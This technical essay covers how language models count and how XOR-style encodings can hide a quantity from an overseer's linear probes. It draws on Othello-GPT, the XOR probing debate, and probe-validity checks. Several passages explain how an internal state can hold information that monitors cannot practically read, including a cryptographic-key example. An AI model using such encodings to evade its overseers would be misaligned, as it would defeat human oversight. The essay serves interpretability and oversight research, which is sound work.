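A model can also add up the instances itself, but its attention heads compute weighted averages rather than sums. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attention layer with no information about position gives the same output for a list as for the same list written twice. The model can work out from an average what share of the items are diamonds, but not how many there are.

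The model can recover the number by including in the average an item that appears a known number of times. Many language models receive a special marker at the start of every text. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to the marker and to each diamond, and none to anything else. With *n* diamonds, the marker gets 1/(*n* + 1) of the weight. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a network that counts in a similar way.

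Large counts are harder to tell apart because the marker's share changes less and less as the number grows. Between 7 and 8 diamonds, it falls from 0.125 to 0.111. Between 70 and 71, it falls by only about 0.0002. Giving the marker more weight helps. If it weighs as much as 70 diamonds, its share falls by 0.0035 between 70 and 71, about 18 times as much. But whatever its weight, going from *n* to *n* + 1 changes its share by at most about 1/(4*n*), so larger counts still need more precision. This is consistent with models generally counting short lists accurately and long ones less accurately, though it doesn't establish that this is the cause.

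Yehudai and colleagues analysed the task of counting how often the last token of a text occurs in it. If the width *d* of the model's state is at least the number *m* of different tokens in the vocabulary, every token can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A single attention head that averages over the whole text then gives each token's share of the text. An ordinary layer can pick out the last token's share and, given the length of the text, convert it to a count. If *m* is at least 2*d*, the directions have to overlap, and the shares interfere with one another. For some texts, the error then grows at least in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the length of the text.

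Some later papers, including one by Ríos-García and colleagues, describe the condition as a width that grows with text length. The current version of the earlier paper compares the width with the vocabulary size. Real language models are far below this threshold, typically with a few thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A model below the threshold can still count by giving weight only to copies of the token being counted. Each of *c* copies gets a weight of about 1/*c*, and a later layer has to turn 1/*c* back into *c*. Yehudai and colleagues state that this layer's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text, which would make the method impractical for long texts. That seems to assume more precision than is needed to round to the nearest whole number. The layer approximates the curve 1/*x* with straight segments, roughly one per unit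 of width, and for counts up to *n*, about √(2*n*) segments keep the error below one half. For counts up to 10,000, that is about 140 segments rather than 10,000.

They also prove a limit for transformers of any depth. For some text made of *N* copies of one token followed by a last token, the error is at least

*N*/2 − *C*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

where *C* depends on the number of layers and on how large the weights may be. The proof uses the two tokens whose representations are closest together. A model with limited weights can't respond very differently to them, although the right answer may be *N* + 1 for one and 1 for the other. For realistic models, however, the limit has little force. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, it guarantees no error until *N* exceeds about 700 × *C*, and *C* can be enormous in a deep network. So it can't explain why models fail on lists of 50 items.

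Small models provide more direct evidence. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 to count every token in texts of 50 to 200 tokens. As the vocabulary grew well beyond the width, accuracy fell until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider and deeper models stayed accurate at larger vocabularies, but their accuracy eventually fell in the same way. The decline was gradual, so the "sharp" threshold in the theory is less visible in practice. Models trained on 50-token texts also failed as soon as the texts got longer.

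These results concern a model that must be able to count any token it is asked about. A model that only counts diamonds needs just one direction for them, however large its vocabulary is. An attention head can average a "diamond" feature over the text, and a later layer can multiply the average by the text's length. A narrow width therefore doesn't rule out storing the number of diamonds, though it makes storing exact totals for everything at once unlikely.

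### Running counts in lists and pictures

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that trained models use to count. They studied two language models and two vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The texts were lists of one to nine fruits, all the same or mixed, and the pictures showed one to nine simple shapes. The main results are for Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, Qwen2.5-VL.

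CountScope uses the model itself to read out the count. It transplants the internal state at one item, such as the third "apple", into a short text that contains a single placeholder item and a question about how many there are. If the model's answer is three, the transplanted state must have carried the number three. This method needs no fitted probe, but it only finds numbers in a form that the model can use.

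In lists of identical fruits, each item's state encoded the number of items so far. The model gave the right number a probability of at least 0.94 for each of the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In mixed lists, the probability was just as high for the first three items but fell to 0.69 for the fourth and 0.12 for the ninth. So for short lists, the model keeps a running count and stores a total at the last item, where a readout can get it without adding anything up.

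The running count continues from wherever it last stood. Suppose the model reads a list of four apples, and the researchers replace the states of the first two with those of the last two from a list of five. A model that recounted the list would answer four, but one that continued from five would count the remaining two apples as the sixth and seventh and answer seven. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports the probability that the models gave the continued count. It averaged 0.82 for Qwen2.5 and 0.70 for Llama 3 when the question came before the list, but only 0.10 and 0.00 when the question came after. A model that reads about a vault before being asked for a count may therefore not keep a clear running count of the diamonds.

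When the question came first, transplanting a single item hardly ever made the language models continue from the new number (average probability 0.00 for Qwen2.5 and 0.03 for Llama 3), possibly because the item was moved without a comma. Commas also carry the count, often more clearly than the fruits do, especially in mixed lists. From the second comma on, each comma holds the number of the next item, so the third comma holds four. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the state of every comma with that of the first, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical fruits and 0.97 for mixed ones.

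Changing the commas can also disrupt the count. With the question first, Qwen2.5 was right about 92% of the time on ordinary lists of identical fruits, but only 17% of the time when some commas were repeated. It was always right without commas, so it has another way to count repeated words. Llama 3 was right only 25% of the time without commas. A readout that appears to count diamonds in a list may be counting punctuation, and a test that uses only neatly punctuated lists wouldn't reveal the difference.

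The running count can also restart. In a list of two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the state at the last apple encodes four, not six. If only one piece of other fruit interrupts the apples, the count continues. A readout fitted to uninterrupted lists would undercount diamonds that a text mentions in separate groups. To get the full count, it would have to find the end of each group and add the group totals.

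The model seems to answer with the highest running count stored anywhere in the list, not just at the end. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last item's state with one from a longer list, the answer tended to match the longer list's count. When they used one from a shorter list, the answer tended to fall by only one, to the count stored at the second-to-last item. The evidence for this was stronger in Qwen2.5-VL than in Qwen2.5.

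The count is also partly independent of what the model is counting. The researchers computed the average difference between the states for two positions in a list, such as the third and the sixth, and added it to the state of the third item. The model's answer tended to rise by three. Differences computed from lists of fruits changed the answer as intended in 68% of cases when the model counted animals. This suggests that labelled counts of one kind of object may help in reading counts of another.

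Larger counts became readable only in later layers. In both main models, the numbers from one to nine appeared in order between about the fifth and sixteenth of 28 layers. Hasani and colleagues conclude that depth limits how far a transformer can count. That may be true of this mechanism but not of transformers generally, since Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates line lengths of up to 150 characters largely within its first two layers.

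Running counts are less distinct in pictures. With five shapes, CountScope gave the right number a probability between 0.34 and 0.76, and the state at the fourth shape was more likely to give five than four. The background often carried more information about the number than the shapes did. In the largest pictures, patches without shapes gave the right total a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches with shapes. Counting the positions where such a feature is active would give a badly wrong total, because the feature represents the number of shapes even at positions that contain none. *Counting Circuits* (2026) also found that vision-language models are precise for small numbers and give noisy estimates for larger ones.

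Dividing a picture into regions can help the model count the shapes in it. When Hasani and colleagues drew lines that split pictures of 10 to 20 shapes into four regions, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. Step-by-step reasoning about undivided pictures reached only 15.3%. The lines also made each region's count clearer. In the last three regions, CountScope gave the right number an average probability of 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the same areas of undivided pictures. An overseer could read these counts and have an ordinary program add them, although many of the readings would still be wrong. Any shape that crosses a line would also need a rule that assigns it to one region.

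## How XOR encodings defeat a simple count

A tally works if the internal state has a separate bit for each item that records whether it is a diamond. But a model could instead store the XOR of that bit and another one. The state still contains everything needed to count the diamonds, but adding up the stored bits gives the wrong number.

### Ten stones and a key

Suppose a tray has ten stones, three of which are diamonds. Let *a* be 1 for a diamond and 0 for any other stone. For each stone, the model stores *s* = *a* XOR *k*, where *k* is a key bit stored elsewhere. The stored bit *s* equals *a* when *k* is 0 and is the opposite of *a* when *k* is 1.

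| | Bits for the ten stones | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds (*a*) | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 |
| Stored bits, one key of 0 for all stones | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 |
| Stored bits, one key of 1 for all stones | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 7 |
| A random key for each stone | 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 5 |
| Stored bits with these random keys | 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 4 |

With one key for the whole tray, the tally is 3 or 7. Someone who knows that most of the stones aren't diamonds can still rule out 7. With a random key for each stone, each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether or not the stone is a diamond. The tally is then about 5, give or take 1.6, whether the tray holds no diamonds or ten.

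Anyone who has both *s* and *k* can recover the original bit:

*a* = *s* + *k* − 2*sk*

The number of diamonds is therefore the tally of the stored bits plus the tally of the keys, minus twice the number of stones for which both are 1. For the random keys in the table, this gives 4 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 3. If the whole tray shares one key, the number of diamonds is the tally of the stored bits when the key is 0, and ten minus that tally when the key is 1.

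The formula multiplies *s* by *k*, which a linear readout can't do. No choice of weights gets around this. A linear readout of the two bits has the form *L*(*s*, *k*) = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*k* + *c*, so its four possible values satisfy

*L*(0, 0) + *L*(1, 1) = *L*(0, 1) + *L*(1, 0)

because both sides equal *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. To return *a*, it would have to give 0 for both terms on the left and 1 for both terms on the right, and 0 is not equal to 2. A threshold doesn't help either. If both terms on the right were above the threshold and neither term on the left was, the right side would be larger than the left.

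With a threshold, a linear readout can get three of the four combinations right, for example by returning 1 whenever either bit is 1, which gives 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. Without a threshold, the best linear readout ignores both bits. An overseer who fitted one to many trays whose keys were random and equally often 0 and 1 would get the same estimate for every tray, the average number of diamonds per tray.

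### Why good predictions don't settle the encoding

A later layer can undo the XOR, so a model that stores *s* and *k* can make exactly the same predictions as one that stores *a* and *k*. Training that rewards only correct predictions therefore doesn't favour storing *a* over storing *s*.

The data can be ambiguous too. Suppose that 30% of a dealer's stones are diamonds and that a clerk flips a coin to put each stone in the left or the right drawer. Let *a* be 1 for a diamond and *b* be 1 for the right drawer, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then *a* XOR *b* equals *b* for the other stones and the opposite of *b* for diamonds, so it is a fair coin flip in both cases. The pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *a* XOR *b*) therefore have the same joint distribution, with 35% each for (0, 0) and (0, 1) and 15% each for (1, 0) and (1, 1). Nobody could tell from a list of such pairs without headings whether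 the second column gave the drawer or the XOR.

By the same reasoning, if half of the stones were diamonds, we couldn't use the statistics to tell "diamond" from "diamond XOR right drawer". If 30% are diamonds, we can, because the XOR is then correlated with the drawer, while being a diamond is not.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before that date. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds first examined later will be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is. For things that are either green or blue, grue is the XOR of "green" and "not examined before the date".

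Green looks simpler than grue because grue's definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define green. This reply is weaker for a neural network, because its architecture and training method determine which features are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained on data with an XOR signal and a simpler but unreliable feature. As the title indicates, training prioritises the simpler one. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, but it gives some reason to expect that plain features are easier for networks to learn than XORs.

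Causal structure can also favour one description. Replacing a glass stone with a diamond changes only *a*, and moving a stone to the other drawer changes only *b*. If the two bits were *a* XOR *b* and *b*, moving a stone would change both. People can therefore change *a* and *b* one at a time, which is a good reason for them to treat "diamond" as the basic concept. But a model can predict the results of all these changes correctly and still store the XOR.

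### Keys that hide the number

XOR with a random key is also a cipher, the one-time pad. If the key isn't in the internal state, the stored bits contain no information about the diamonds, so no readout of them can help. If the key is there, one multiplication per stone recovers everything.

With a pseudorandom key, the state can determine the number of diamonds even though an overseer has no practical way to compute it. Suppose there are a million stones, and a cryptographic program expands a secret 128-bit seed into a million key bits. The overseer can see the stored bits and knows the program, but not the seed. If only 3% of the stones are diamonds, a wrong seed will almost certainly give a count of about 500,000, while the right seed will give about 30,000, so the stored bits determine the answer. But if the program is secure, no known method of finding the seed is much faster than trying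 the possibilities one by one. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸. With the seed, an ordinary computer could count the diamonds in under a second.

If a model's behaviour depends on the diamonds, the model must contain something that undoes the encoding, so the overseer can look for the key in its weights and other activations. Ordinary training shows no sign of producing ciphers like this, but the example means that no general method can be guaranteed to read out every number that an internal state determines.

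### Black and white, mine and yours

Ordinary training produced a simple XOR encoding in a network that learned the board game Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's predicted moves were illegal.

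Li and colleagues then tried to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes that were small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%.

The linear probes did little better than a probe that knew which squares were occupied but had to guess the colours. About 53% of the squares were empty, so guessing the colour of the other 47% would give an error rate of about 23.5%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that because the linear probes failed, a sceptic could argue that the network hadn't really learned to represent the board.

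Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6% accurate. Probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%, a little lower than the figure from Li and colleagues.

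If *a* is 1 for a black disc and *k* is 1 when it is white's turn, "mine" is *a* XOR *k*. The key *k* is the same for every disc and changes with every turn. Suppose the board has 12 black discs and 8 white ones. The tally of "mine" is 12 if it is black's turn and 8 if it is white's. If black places a disc and turns over two white ones, the board has 15 black discs and 6 white ones, and it is white's turn. The tally of "mine" falls from 12 to 6, although the number of black discs has risen.

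The relative code suits the network's task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this code by pushing its activations along the probe's directions to change a disc's owner, then comparing the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar board features, so the code may not be unique to one network.

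A feature that seems basic to people may be an XOR of the features the network uses. For example, an observer who knows whether a piece is "mine" and whose turn it is has to XOR the two to work out whether the piece is black.

### Do language models store arbitrary XORs?

In Othello, the XOR is useful for the task. Language models may also store XORs with no apparent use, a possibility raised in a dispute that began over a method for finding what a model represents as true.

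The method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labelled examples. It makes two versions of each question, for example one followed by "Yes" and one followed by "No". It looks for a linear readout that gives the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't close to one half. Truth should pass this test, because exactly one of the two answers is right. To prevent the readout from simply detecting the word "No", the method first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions.

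Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can pass the test too. For any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it mentions diamonds, a readout that returns the property for the "Yes" version and its opposite for the "No" version always gives probabilities that add up to 1. This readout computes the XOR of the property and the answer word. In experiments, the method sometimes picked up prominent but irrelevant features, such as whether the text contained the word "banana" or "shed".

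The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubted that a linear readout could do this, since it would require the model to represent the XOR linearly, meaning that a linear probe could read it accurately. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model did represent it. He suspected that this was common, though he didn't claim it was true of every pair of features. Marks thought the idea so implausible that he ran experiments in January 2024 to refute it, but the results supported Shah.

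Marks used 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, at each statement's final full stop. He trained linear probes for the features and their XORs on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

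In every case Marks examined, a linear probe identified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly, whereas a probe limited to the two separate features would reach 75%. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is the most surprising case because it has no obvious use. Marks then split the statements into negated and ordinary groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group, so that no linear probe could detect "not" itself. Probes could still detect its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with truth. He got similar results with the names at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

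Two other attempts to find such XORs were less successful. One researcher used a different model and put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews. Linear probes identified the name and the review's sentiment more than 90% of the time, but the XOR of the two at most 75% of the time. Other researchers tested the very small language model Pythia-70m and found more than 75% accuracy on the XOR only in the last layer and at one point in training. These tests were informal, but they suggest that the effect isn't universal.

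### Where the XORs might come from

A small extra term in the activations is enough to explain the result. Suppose the state is

*h* = *a* **v** + *b* **w** + *ab* **u**

where **v**, **w** and **u** are independent directions. Since *a* XOR *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, a linear readout can now get the XOR by adding up the positions along the three directions with the right weights. The model doesn't have to compute an XOR as such. Any systematic difference in how it represents *a* when *b* is also present will do.

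Such differences could arise by accident. One commenter on the experiments suggested that attention heads that handle both *a* and *b* have to divide their attention, so each feature looks slightly different when the other is present. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that a probe combines weak signals from many other features that each correlate slightly with *ab*. But he found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy for unrelated features.

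Random processing by many layers doesn't seem to be enough to make XORs linearly readable. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but didn't exceed 75% accuracy on their XOR. In a separate toy test with randomly initialised layers, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

Alternatively, the model may compute XORs because they are useful. The early layers don't have enough information to determine which combinations of features will matter later, so they might compute many of them in advance. If a task requires an XOR, training can produce a neuron dedicated to it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on an XOR rule, in which one neuron's activation averaged 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

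Marks also objected that a model that stored the XOR of every group of features would need an implausible amount of room, since twenty features have more than a million such XORs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) weakens this objection a little by showing that a single layer can store exponentially many linearly accessible features relative to its neurons. But that result requires few features to be active at once, and the XOR of anything with a fair coin flip is active half the time. Shah's more convincing answer is that XORs of three or more features may be much rarer than XORs of two, because they are less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

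### How a hidden XOR spoils the count

Suppose an overseer fits a probe for diamonds using only photographs taken in daylight. Let *a* be 1 if a stone is a diamond, and let *b* be 1 if the photograph was taken under a lamp. In every training photograph *b* is 0, so *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, and a probe that happens to read the XOR will make no errors in training. Under the lamp *b* is 1, which flips every label, so the probe will report seven diamonds in a tray of ten stones that has three.

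A fitted probe will more likely use a mixture of both features. Suppose that *a* moves the state a distance α along one direction, and *a* XOR *b* moves it a distance γ along a perpendicular one. With a small penalty on large weights, the fitted readout uses each direction in proportion to its strength. Under the lamp, it returns 1 − *r* for a diamond and *r* for anything else, where

*r* = γ² / (α² + γ²)

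Adding up these readings for *N* items, *n* of which are diamonds, gives *n* + *r*(*N* − 2*n*).

| Strength of the XOR compared with *a* | Sum for 3 diamonds among 10 items | Sum for 20 diamonds among 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| No XOR | 3 | 20 |
| Half as strong | 3.8 | 212 |
| Equally strong | 5 | 500 |
| Only the XOR | 7 | 980 |

If the XOR feature is half as strong as the other feature, a diamond gives a reading of 0.8 and any other item gives 0.2. Counting the items that read above 0.5 still gives the exact number of diamonds, while adding up the readings for 1,000 items gives a total more than ten times too high. This favours applying a threshold to each item before adding, at least when the activations aren't too noisy. If the two features are equally strong, every item gives 0.5 and no threshold can separate diamonds from other items.

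Shah's main reply to Marks was that basic features are probably stronger than their XORs. Marks's data support this. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third most variable directions of the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe fitted to Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, which it shouldn't have if the XOR were equally strong.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, suggests why probes might favour a basic feature even when its XOR with another feature is also readable. He trained a small network with 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were active. For any pair, the network's neurons fell into four groups that responded differently to the two inputs. A linear readout can compute any function of the pair, including XOR, from the four groups' totals. But in his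 worked example, reading the XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single input. A penalty on large weights therefore usually favours the single input, although Newgas notes that some kinds of penalty can reverse this.

### Truth and negation

Truth probes sometimes fail in the way Marks feared. His own probe, fitted to ordinary statements, transferred poorly to negated ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann, whose truth probes also failed on negations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as an ordinary case of learning a feature that matches the intended one on the training data, and argues that such a probe still reveals real information in the activations.

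*Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along another when they are negated. This pattern can also be described with a general direction, which separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and a polarity direction, which separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction is therefore an XOR of truth and negation.

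For "Chicago is not in Madagascar", this XOR represents whether the statement would be true without the "not". A model could plausibly compute that first and apply the negation afterwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this order. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more. So a basic feature can be weaker than its XOR in some layers, and which of the two counts as basic can change as the model processes the text.

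### Recovering the count

The first remedy is to vary the suspected key. The overseer in the example should photograph diamonds and other stones both in daylight and under the lamp. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses such a design for truth and negation, and the same arithmetic works for diamonds. Let **d**₀ be the average state for diamonds minus the average for other stones in daylight, and let **d**₁ be the same difference under the lamp. If the state contains *a* along **v** and *a* XOR *b* along **u**, then

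**d**₀ = **v** + **u**, **d**₁ = **v** − **u**

Half the sum of the differences **d**₀ and **d**₁ gives the direction for *a*, and half their difference gives the direction for the XOR. If **d**₁ is close to −**d**₀, the state stores almost only the XOR.

Marks worried that the training data would have to vary in every feature the model represents. This requirement is manageable for features that someone has thought of. If twenty of them vary at random and independently of the diamonds, forty examples leave only about one chance in 500,000 that *a* XOR some combination of them matches *a*, or its opposite, in every example. A real probe needs more examples because of noise. A feature that stays constant because nobody thought of it is a harder problem. Testing the probe on data from new sources can reveal such a feature, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language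 Models* prioritizes performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data for this kind of reason.

Varying the key helps only if *a* has its own linear direction. If the state holds *s* and *k* but not *a*, the next remedy is to add products of activations to the readout. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mixed two bits into 64 activations and fitted probes for whether the bits were equal, which is the opposite of their XOR. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a probe with all pairwise products of activations was right every time.

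Lee and Kondor also tested XORs of simple statements in two Pythia models. A linear readout failed there too, while a readout with products succeeded. These readouts received only the scores of separate probes for each statement, so the models' full activations might still have contained the XOR in linear form. The result therefore doesn't contradict Marks.

The number of products grows quickly. With 512 activations, a full set requires 131,841 weights, and fitting them took Lee and Kondor 44 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. With 768 activations, they couldn't complete the fitting with the computing power they had. A cheaper option is to multiply only two linear readouts:

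π(*h*) = (*u*·*h* + *c*)(*v*·*h* + *d*) + *w*·*h* + *e*

If *s* and *k* can each be read linearly, computing *a* = *s* + *k* − 2*sk* requires only a linear readout plus one product of two linear readouts. In a test with 64 activations where the answer was the product of two hidden numbers, this form had an R² of 0.984 with 196 weights, while the full set of products needed 2,145 weights for a perfect score. A readout with many more products, or a neural network probe, might learn to calculate an answer that the model never worked out.

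The remaining remedy is to look for the model's own frame of reference, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. One way to start is to divide the examples by a candidate key and fit a separate linear probe to each part. If a probe for black discs works on black's turns, another works on white's turns, and their weights are nearly opposite, the network probably records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour. The task can suggest candidate keys, such as whose turn it is, who is speaking, or whether a sentence is negated.

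Once the frame is known, the products are unnecessary. A program can count "mine" and "yours" discs with linear probes and check whose turn it is. The number of black discs is the "mine" count on black's turns and the "yours" count on white's. Similarly, a model that follows a negotiation between two diamond dealers might record which stones belong to whoever is speaking. To find out how many diamonds one dealer owns, a program would have to check who is speaking before choosing which count to use.

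## Testing whether a readout measures the amount

Fitting a probe, building a tally or undoing an XOR gives an overseer a candidate readout. Accuracy on fresh examples is a weak test of it, because those examples usually share the quirks of the ones used for fitting. Each check below tests for a particular fault, so a readout can pass one and fail another.

### Things that rise with the number

Forty diamonds cover more of a photograph than ten do, and a list of them takes more words, so a readout of area or length will look like a count on most data. To tell the difference, the overseer needs examples in which area and length don't increase with the number of diamonds.

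Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, ran this check on a network that had never received a number. They modelled a child who puts small objects into a bowl, takes them out or shakes the bowl. The network received pictures from before and after each action and learned to identify the action. No training scene had more than three objects. The network mapped each picture to a point in a two-dimensional space, and the points fell along a line in order of the number of objects. The readout is a picture's distance from the empty scene, divided by the distance between zero objects and one.

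If all the objects were identical, the brightness of the picture would reveal their number. In the harder version of the experiment, the objects were squares 10 to 30 pixels wide that varied in contrast, so a few large squares could cover more of the picture than many small ones.

Kondapaneni and Perona then compared pictures with similar numbers of squares, such as 16 and 18. Keeping both numbers fixed, they checked whether the network made more mistakes when a property it might be using instead of number would lead to the wrong answer. They tested overall brightness, the total area of the squares, and the area of the region that encloses them all. None had a large systematic effect. Some had a slight effect, but sometimes in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the network were using them instead of number.

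In one set of three pictures, the picture of 14 squares had 12.9% more total area than the picture of 16, and the picture of 18 had 28.6% less. The readout, which tends to underestimate, gave 14.4 for the 16 squares. If it measured area, it should have given about 16.3 for the 14 squares and 10.3 for the 18. It actually gave 13.2 and 15.6. This is good evidence against area, but the study covers only three substitutes for the number. Others, such as the total length of the squares' outlines, also rise with the number.

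In text, when a probe reads something other than the amount, it is usually reading position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study fitted a second set of probes after shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The original probes beat the second set in all 50 cases.

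The same method works for counts. If lists of 100 items usually contain 20 diamonds and lists of 200 usually contain 40, an overseer can shuffle the diamond counts among lists of equal length and train a second probe on the shuffled counts. The second probe can still use length to predict the count, so only the original probe's advantage over it is evidence of a count.

### A probe that does the work itself

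Suppose the examples are inventories from fifty dealers whose stocks hardly change. A probe with enough weights can learn to recognise each dealer and output its stock size, even if the model hasn't counted the items.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this ability. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

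| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large network could have memorised most of them. Dropout, a popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

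For the inventories, the control task would assign each dealer a random number and test whether the probe can predict it from new inventories by the same dealers. Shuffling the counts separately for every inventory would not work, because nothing the probe memorised in training would recur in the test.

Selectivity remains a standard check for probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline. But it can mislead, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows. A prompting-based probe in that study got 74% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other tests indicated the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe, since the model's states may also contribute. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)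 proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the states. By this measure, a probe that has to memorise its answers scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

### Usable information

Whether the probe or the model did the work is partly a question of how much work the probe may do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this limit part of the definition of information. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the plans it describes, although someone without the key can't use any of it. Usable information depends on a set *V* of permitted readouts. Each readout *q* in *V* gives a probability to every possible number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write the definition as

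*I*ᵥ(*R* → *N*) = *H*ᵥ(*N*) − *H*ᵥ(*N* | *R*)

where *R* is the internal state and *N* is the number. The last term is the lowest average penalty that any readout in *V* can achieve when it sees the state, and the penalty for one example is log(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability given to the true number. *H*ᵥ(*N*) is the lowest average penalty for readouts that don't see the state. So the usable information is the improvement that the state makes possible.

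Suppose half of the stones are diamonds, and the state stores the bit for whether each stone is a diamond only as its XOR with a random key, along with the key. The state then has no usable information about which stones are diamonds if *V* contains only linear readouts, but it has one full bit per stone if *V* also allows products of activations. In these terms, a stored amount is one that readouts can recover with little computation.

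A network can't add information about the diamonds by processing its input, but *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make existing information more usable. An overseer can check for this by fitting the same kind of readout to the raw input and to the internal state. If the readout from the internal state is no more accurate, it gives no evidence that the model has done any counting.

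### Maps that fit any algorithm

A more ambitious test checks whether a network follows a whole algorithm, such as "find the diamonds, add them up, report the total". Researchers look for a map that converts the network's state into the algorithm's variables. They then replace the count for one input with the count from another, convert the variables back into a network state, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

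Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume, among other things, that different inputs give different states and that the states can produce every output. Because of the first assumption, a flexible map can identify the input from its state and label that state with whatever the algorithm would compute. Because of the second, when someone changes the count, the map can give a state that happens to produce the predicted output.

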